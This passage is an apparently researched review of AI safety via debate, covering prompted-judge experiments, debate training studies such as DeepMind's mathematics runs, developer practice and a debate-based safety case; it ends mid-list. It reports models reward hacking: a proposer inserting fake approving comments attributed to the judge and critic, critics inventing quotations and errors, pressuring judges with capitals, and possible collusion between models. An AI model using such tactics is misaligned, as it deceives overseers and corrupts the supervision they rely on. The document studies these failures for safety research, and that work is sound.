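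| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its similar decline after debate was not significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, ended up close to chance.

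Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human supervisors and doubtful for weaker models. But people began at 41% accuracy, while the five larger models began at 85% or more and had little room to improve. The larger models also remained far more accurate than people. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people. The study is therefore evidence about which judges learn from a debate rather than which judges are better.

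Carro and colleagues also gave the models something to correct by writing a general belief into each judge's instructions. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the rest. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while the other three large models barely changed. Such instructions may imitate human prejudice poorly, because a model that sticks to a false belief in its instructions might just be following them.

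Using more model judges didn't help either. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion mostly led judges to join the majority. In panels of three, a judge alone in holding the true general belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge alone in holding the false one switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern.

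Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the style of an argument can sway human judges too, whether or not the side it favours is right.

### What best predicts a benefit

Elasky and colleagues found the best predictor so far by studying debates in which the judge sees the whole problem. One model wrote a program for a coding-contest problem or solved an abstract puzzle about coloured grids. A copy of that model, the critic, said whether the solution was right and explained why. A weaker model then judged the solution, and the researchers checked its verdict automatically. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

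Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
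| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The third is partly due to the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points.

Of the three coding pairs, the only one that gained from debate was the one whose critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by looking at the solution alone. In the other two, the critic had essentially no such advantage. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, because the pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Being able to check solutions better than write them was not enough either, because every debater could do that.

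The judge also had to check what the critic said. In a review of correct verdicts from the three successful pairs, judges had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards bad work. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairs and had no clear effect on the scores.

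One objection in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, was that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards even-handed judges. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them and about 0.40 when it approves 90%, although it is right half the time in both cases. But a judge that had only become stricter would also have rejected more correct solutions, and the judges in the successful pairs did not, so the gain seems real.

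The other objection was that a critic who is free to agree with the solution is an extra grader, not an adversary. The researchers conceded that their format was not adversarial. The judges who benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a developer could have got similar labels by asking the critic directly. A judge is worth having if the critic may be dishonest, but this format gave critics no reason to mislead the judge.

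A judge seems to benefit from debate when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge can check what they say. Many of the other results still fit this condition. In the hidden-story debates, the debaters knew much more than the judge, and the marked quotes gave the judge evidence it could rely on. In Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro could learn little as a judge of debates between copies of itself, while Gemma 7B may have been too weak to use what it read. Most of Carro and colleagues' larger models already knew most of the answers.

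This is still a hypothesis. It rests on only five pairs, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking always appeared together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues say their measure does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides. They recommend that developers test both the critic and the judge before using debate to score a new kind of task.

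### Why these tests cannot show what training would do

Correct verdicts in these studies show that the judge can handle the arguments today's models make. Training would change those arguments by rewarding whichever ones win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a model is only a stand-in for training it.

For example, suppose ordinary honest arguments win 88% of the time and a certain misleading tactic always wins, but debaters use the tactic in only 1% of their arguments. The tactic would then have little effect on the average accuracy measured in an experiment. If a debater's reward is its chance of winning, the formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF predicts that the debater would use the tactic in 10% of its arguments at β = 20 and 80% at β = 50. In debate training, the opponent also learns and might find an answer to the tactic, but a test with fixed models can't show which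 side would learn faster.

The dishonest debaters may also be unusually weak, because developers had trained these models, like GPT-4 in the 2023 study, to be honest. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both list this as a limitation. A model that had learned to deceive could be a much harder opponent.

The tests also don't show whether debate would make a model's answers more truthful. In most of them, as in the human debates, the experimenter assigns the answers that the debaters defend. When a model chooses its own answer, it gives the one it would have given without the debate, because it hasn't been trained on judges' verdicts.

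These limits could also hide some of debate's benefits. Extra rounds may help debaters who have learned how to answer an opponent, even if they don't help prompted models. Judges might also improve if developers trained them to assess debates. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts, but left open whether rebuttals would help in training.

Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts is a small step towards training, but it leaves the model unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters. This made judges more accurate, whereas training consultants to persuade did not.

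## Training models to debate

Researchers have trained language models to debate since 2023. In the first experiments, they assigned each debater an answer, as in the tests of prompted models, and measured whether judges became more accurate. In 2026 researchers began letting the model write its own answer, so they could also measure whether debate training improves those answers, which is the purpose of the 2018 proposal.

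### Debaters with assigned answers

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training Anthropic's Claude 2 to debate on the hidden science-fiction stories from the human debates. Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent, so each debater gave one argument without seeing the other side's. The judge, another version of Claude 2, scored each answer, and the reward was the difference between the two scores. If the judge scored answer A 1.5 higher than answer B, the argument for A received a reward of 1.5 and the argument for B received −1.5.

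The judge was also trained, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The gain came from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers. Better debaters don't explain it, because the figures compare successive judges on the same set of debaters. The debaters did win more often as training went on, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. Better guessing doesn't explain the gain either, since a judge trained on the same questions without reading any arguments stayed at about 67%.

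Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, so any change in its accuracy had to come from them. They used the same kind of hidden story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first tuned on people's verdicts in earlier studies, because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, and then trained on their own:

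1. At each turn, the debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. The debate continues from each speech, and the judge's final confidence in that side becomes the speech's score.
3. The debater learns to prefer the higher-scoring speech.

The third step uses a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model using pairs of its outputs. The standard method records only which output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches score r₀ and r₁, the debater learns to prefer the first with probability

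P = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 · (r₀ − r₁)))

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the alternative leaves the judge 50% confident, the target preference for the first speech is about 80%. If the judge's confidence is 52% and 50%, the target is only about 53%, so small and possibly random differences have little influence.

During this training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

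After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, though that estimate was noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with GPT-4o, which was not used in training, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

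To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge read two consultants, one for each answer:

| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, read separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Showing the judge both sides together accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between a single consultant and a debate. Training the debaters against each other and letting them reply account for at most the other two. The judge was just as accurate when each side spoke only once, and so could not reply, as in longer debates. These results fit poorly with the original theory that honesty wins because a lie is easier to refute than to defend. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from comparing the evidence for two answers.

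### Selection as a substitute for training

When a model proposes its own answer and a critic attacks it, the most important result is the proposer's accuracy. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment first imitated it by selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read each solution with each of its critiques and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. Choosing, from several critiques, the one that lowers the judge's estimate most imitates a trained critic. Choosing the solution that the judge rates highest after reading those chosen critiques imitates a trained proposer.

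On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Showing the judge a critique was enough to remove this effect. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on coding problems and on puzzles about coloured grids, but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. To control for the extra text in longer debates, the researchers had a proposer without a critic produce reasoning as long as a whole debate. Debate still did better on the code and the puzzles, but not on the proofs.

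Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. If this also held in real training, a developer could get most of debate's benefit from a fixed critic, and having two players improve against each other would matter much less than the 2018 proposal assumed. But the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment calls the result on critics inconclusive.

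Selection can also miss rare attacks that training would reinforce. If one critique in 10,000 contains an attack that always fools the judge, only about one in 1,000 batches of ten critiques will include such an attack.

### A critic that learned to attack everything

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning itself in 2026, and their critic did learn an attack of this kind. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during debate training, to a level between those reached by training on the judge's opinion alone and by training on the true answers.

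But the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, as Kenton and colleagues note when comparing this experiment with their own. It called solutions inadequate in strong language whether they were right or wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

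The answers kept improving while the verdicts got worse, probably because this kind of training compares each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge used to accept 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and now accepts 30% and 10%. It rejects far more correct solutions than before, but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to produce them. The proposer learns more slowly because the difference has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20, and it would learn nothing if the critic won every time.

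Even without debate training, a critic can strongly influence the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge in one pair of Qwen models had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This is partly because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. A judge that mostly follows the critic is useful only while the critic's goal is accuracy, but debate training rewards the critic for winning.

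Another way to restrain a critic is to check its objections. In *RLAC* (2025), a related training method, the critic names one requirement that an answer probably fails to meet, and an outside checker tests whether the answer meets it. The critic gets no credit for unfounded objections, but the method needs a checker that can determine whether an objection is correct.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

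Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob states probabilities instead of looking for the flaw, has a mathematical guarantee but little experimental support. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it, again using questions about long stories. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger models judged the final claims.

Bob trained on the judge's labels, with a penalty of (y − p)², where p is his probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Always saying 50% costs 0.25 per claim. Alice trained by reinforcement learning, with one update for every five of Bob's. Neither learned much:

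| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are about right | His accuracy stayed near 60%, with no clear trend |
| Subclaims support the claim above them | They drifted away from it |
| Each player finds a good strategy against the other | Alice's behaviour hardly changed, and her average reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final judgement is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

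Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into something models can learn by ordinary training, and argue that model size is not the main reason. Their evidence does not establish this. Alice barely moved from where she started, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the incentives would have led her. Models with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear learning, but those models are still small, and the larger one was trained for only 120 iterations. The debates were too shallow for the long, obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to handle. The experiment does show that a model has to be able to break a claim into sensible parts before rewarding it for doing so can help.

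### Google DeepMind's training runs

The most detailed evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a much more capable model and published the results in August 2026. They used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

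Each debate was short:

1. Alice, the proposer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and responds in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, and could reason privately before writing in either one. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of training.

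For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, using the judge's verdict on her solution (RLAIF), and with rewards for matching the true answer (RLVR). The highest accuracy that each method reached on the test problems was:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

True answers show roughly what perfect supervision could achieve, so one way to measure debate is by how much of the gap it closes:

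(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks because it rests on four debate runs, three judge-only runs and only one run with true answers. If that last run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher than the judge-only peak at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

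Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without the true answers cannot see the peak and so doesn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept climbing, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. Comparing peaks therefore overstates how well the judge-only method would do in practice, since finding its peak required the true answers.

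### How the judge came to approve wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. The MCC combines the counts of correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN) and wrong solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

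A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. An invented example shows why this is more informative than the reward. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, early in training and again after she has learned to win over the judge:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
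| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Alice is no better at mathematics, but her reward has risen by a third. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when it judged alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

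One of the published examples is a puzzle about a secretary's in-tray. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, each going on top of the pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over the possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, in which she also attributed approving remarks to Bob and the judge and predicted an "easy win".

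Unlike a mathematical method, tricks like this work on almost any problem. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, it scored much better on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller when the judge's verdicts determined the reward, perhaps because whatever impressed the judge on one problem tended to impress it on the next. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that being able to fool the judge on even a few problems might affect a model's behaviour much more widely.

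Debate stopped Alice from impersonating the judge, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or not justified. In one late debate, Alice claimed to have found the minimum value of an expression in three positive numbers. Bob replied that no three positive numbers could produce her value, and the judge rightly rejected her answer. Bob also learned to quibble about wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won him a few votes, but rarely a majority.

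In most runs, Bob's instructions were to confirm a correct solution. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. Bob ended up behaving the same way whether he was instructed to be honest or adversarial, because in both cases he received more reward when Alice lost.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that models might go through cycles of forgetting and relearning during training. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training play each other. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling.

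### Keeping the critic under control

The word limit was essential because the judge favoured longer arguments. In early runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob has a built-in advantage because he sees her solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might raise.

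Even with the word limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's errors were catastrophic. He was more aggressive at 150 words than at 100 and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy held up. The researchers expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

They do not mind if Bob lies, because users would see only Alice's first answer, and Bob's role is to make that answer as strong as possible. But a limit that stops him from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. A contest problem often has an error that someone can describe in a few sentences, but a long research argument may not. In an obfuscated argument, Bob cannot locate the error at all.

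Simpler ways to protect the judge did not work. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it compared two solutions instead of assessing one. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Weaker judges and misleading players

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a handicapped judge. It could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a debate, Alice quickly learned to exploit this judge. Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. With the reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge when she could not reply.

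The reply made no difference with the normal judge, whose performance was already stable. Elasky and colleagues, who used prompted models, had also found no benefit from replies. A further round may therefore be useful only when training has taught the critic to mislead the judge and the judge cannot detect the deception alone.

The transcripts support this explanation, but they also show that both players learned to argue badly. Facing the handicapped judge, Bob regularly invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, she wrote in capital letters and made accusations of her own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without her reply, and the solutions improved.

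In another test, the researchers told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes mentioning the instruction in the solution itself. As training continued, she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. This happened with and without debate, though debate again led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge.

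When Bob was also instructed to mislead and the judge was handicapped, training still restored Alice's accuracy, because solving the problem was the easiest way for her to win. But Bob kept inventing errors, which worked well enough because the judge kept believing him.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because training can easily override an instruction in a prompt. They did not test models that have learned to deceive, which they leave to future work.

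### Whether the critic needs to learn

The DeepMind results seem to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that a critic helps just as much without being optimised. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did no better than the judge alone and sometimes did worse. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

Both findings could be correct. Arcadia Alignment chose from at most 20 solutions, which may be too few for the proposer to find weaknesses in a fixed critic, whereas over a long training run Alice has time to learn what a fixed Bob misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one. Both results are tentative, since one comes from a small set of questions and the other from early runs that the researchers describe only briefly.

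In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice's solutions and trained Bob, the critic, using the true answers. Bob learned reasonably well when his task was to say whether each solution was correct, but improved only slowly when it was to bring the judge to the correct verdict. He could tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

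The researchers' rule for winning may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob shows that one of her steps is invalid, her answer might still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. In the 2018 theory, by contrast, the judge only has to check one small step.

All of this evidence also comes from mathematics, where there is a correct answer for the judge to find. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when the question involves values or has no agreed answer. They say they do not fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable, or why accuracy levels off below the level achieved with true answers.

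### Why two similar experiments disagree

The DeepMind experiment closely resembles the one by Wells and colleagues, and the solutions improved in both. But in the Wells experiment the judge got worse during debate training, while DeepMind's judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without debate.

Kenton and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task being too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used, and Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words, apparently to leave it room to improve. Easy problems are poorly suited to training a critic because they leave few real errors to expose. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that exposes only real errors can win at most 10% of debates, and has to mislead the judge to win more. That limit rises to 30% if 70% of solutions are correct.

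This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critic took over on the harder problems when it had no word limit. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained could write several hundred words, and it also had the last word in the longer version of their debate, whereas Alice had it in DeepMind's. The judges differed too, as DeepMind's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, normally reasoned step by step and was warned in its instructions that Bob would look for flaws even in correct solutions. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning at length, Bob swayed it easily as well.

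The two groups also emphasise different kinds of hacking. DeepMind's main result is that debate stops the proposer from winning approval for wrong answers, while Wells and colleagues focused on a critic that gets correct answers rejected. A method can reduce one kind of hacking and increase the other, and a word limit directly constrains only the critic. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit, and then with harder problems, would show how much each of these differences matters.

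## What developers use instead, and why not debate

No developer is known to have trained a released model by debate. The methods developers disclose are mostly the ones debate was meant to improve on.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes alignment work at several stages, from choosing pretraining data to grading answers during reinforcement learning, but does not mention debate. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

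Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, as ways of making models follow content safety policies. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF. xAI similarly uses an AI judge. According to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model rates how severe any undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward to match. The judge works without an opposing model to help it find what it has missed.

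Documents like these are weak evidence that debate is absent, because developers publish only part of their training recipes and could be using debate without disclosing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, about one of which covers model training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentions novel reinforcement learning techniques but does not describe them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data, which would not reveal how the company calculated rewards. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, Google says it withholds further details of its training data for security reasons.

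The state of the research is better evidence. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their results on mathematics an encouraging early step and said the most critical open question was whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers. They would probably have written something different if their company already trained its released models with debate.

Some products include a critic, but it works at run time. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* reported that Google's safeguards for AI agents in Chrome include an "alignment critic" that vetoes actions the user did not intend. Like multi-agent debate, a veto does not change the model's weights. AI-written critiques that help human raters resemble debate more closely and are simpler.

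Run-time debate is also a poor substitute if the models may already be misaligned. Kenton and colleagues point out that two such models could easily collude to fool the judge. They think it is better to train models by debate first, while they are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and then occasionally run a full debate after release to catch bad behaviour.

### Models that argued badly

For most of the time since 2018, models could not argue well enough for debate to work. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in 2023, debate no longer outperformed a single adviser. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that models still weren't very good at debating or judging.

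Rohin Shah, a co-author of DeepMind's training study, held a similar view before the results came in. He agreed that debate did not work yet and thought model capability was a key bottleneck, possibly the only one. He compared debate to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which he thought weak models had also held back until about 2024.

DeepMind's results fit this, at least for mathematics, since its critic learned to find real gaps in solutions. But the researchers did not repeat the training with an older model, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the model's capability and how much from a better set-up. Weak debating also doesn't explain why developers don't use debate now, because the trained model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and developers had much stronger models by late 2026.

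Timing may partly explain why developers have not used debate. DeepMind published its study in August 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Nobody could have rebuilt a training process around the findings in a few weeks, so the absence of debate from that autumn's models is weak evidence about whether developers will adopt it.

### Feedback that was good enough

Debate has little to offer when a program can check the answer. Training on true answers worked better than training with debate in DeepMind's experiment, and Kenton and colleagues say that anyone who had true answers would simply use them. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from tasks with checkable answers, especially mathematics and code.

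Developers may also get much of a model's good behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had only been pretrained. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning seemed to account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The team had not expected this, and warned that it might not hold for other developers' models or for later versions of Gemini. Debate changes the reward in reinforcement learning, so it might add little to properties that a model already has by then.

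Shah gave a similar reason for not yet using MONA, another DeepMind method, which stops a model from learning multi-step schemes to raise its reward. He thought developers could use it almost immediately, but saw no point while RLHF and checkable rewards aligned models well enough without the added burden.

This explanation fits the record well, but what counts as "good enough" depends on which failures a developer can see. Developers know that reward hacking happens, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included tests for it. In every set-up that Kenton and colleagues tried, a model trained only on an AI judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge, but a developer without the correct answers might mistake the rising reward for progress.

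### A better judge instead of a critic

Debate helps least when the judge already knows most of what the debaters know. Experiments with prompted models suggested this. In DeepMind's training runs, debate raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a smaller model as the judge. A developer can instead judge with its best existing model, which may be only slightly weaker than the one in training. The developer then has less to gain from debate and can keep its training simple.

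Kenton and colleagues doubt that a stronger judge will be enough in the long run. They suspect that strong optimisation will eventually find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments support only part of it. The handicapped judge failed sooner than the normal one, but the normal one was still a small model. Nobody knows whether a much better judge would also fail before training finished. Swapping in a better judge is easier than building a two-player training system, so a developer could reasonably try that first.

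### Controlling the critic without an answer key

A developer who uses debate has to stop Bob, the critic, from exploiting the judge. DeepMind needed a word limit to do this in its runs. Allowing draws did not help; in early runs, debates with that option did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues want to try other protocols, and to add rules against the critic's cruder tactics to the judge's instructions.

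These problems are harder to detect without an answer key. DeepMind's researchers knew that the unrestricted critic was ruining the training because they saw accuracy collapse, and that a 150-word limit was safe because accuracy held up. A developer training a model to write policy reports would have no such measure, and could not easily tell a critic that had found serious flaws from one that had learned to pressure the judge into agreeing.

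Kenton and colleagues suggest using a smaller debater and judge in training on such tasks, and measuring progress with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. That should be good enough for research, but it is less useful to a developer training its strongest model, because the developer has no stronger one to measure progress with. It would have to hope that rules tuned on small models, or on mathematics, still worked.

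### What debate training costs

Kenton and colleagues describe several costs compared with training on a lone judge's verdicts:

- They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable.
- About half of each batch of training examples went to the critic, whom users never meet.
- The model needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy.
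- One set of weights played both roles, so learning one role could interfere with the other. Separate models would avoid this but double the memory needed.
- The code became more complex, and reinforcement learning became harder in general.

If Alice's learning slowed in exact proportion to the learning rate and to her share of the batch, she would need eight times as many steps. Training rarely scales this exactly, so she could need far fewer. Bob's critiques also require computation that a lone judge does not need.

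Cost can't fully explain why developers don't use debate, because they pay for other safety measures they find worthwhile. When Astra works for outside customers, OpenAI monitors all of its tool use for signs of misalignment, at what it calls significant compute cost. A developer can add a monitor to a finished model and remove it if it doesn't work, but debate changes the training run, where a mistake could spoil the model.

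Michael expected debate to need as much investment as developers have put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback, before it could give competitive results. This would favour organisations that already have those resources, and he thought the risk would be hard to reduce in advance. He also pointed out that when both debaters defend wrong answers, it isn't clear how to pick a winner in a way that moves the model towards the right one. The DeepMind study has since got a useful result without human judges, and its one-sided format avoids choosing between two wrong answers. But it used problems with definite answers, so Michael could still be right about the human effort that other tasks would need.

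Some researchers think safety teams need not push for debate, because people trying to make models more useful would adopt it anyway if it improved feedback. Shah was inclined to bet against this. He expected debate to show its benefits only after researchers got many small design decisions right, and each attempt to be expensive because it meant training two players. The history of the word limit supports him, since a team that tried debate for a few weeks without one might well have given up.

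A two-point gain from debate training on problems that a program can already check gives developers little reason to rebuild their training process. Nobody has yet shown a gain on tasks where developers have no such check.

### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need in order to argue that training a model by debate had made it safe. Most of the team were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

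Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is somewhat better at it than people. The main worry is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and produces a paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The company then resets the data centre. Training uses prover-estimator debate or something like it. The developer has to defend four claims:

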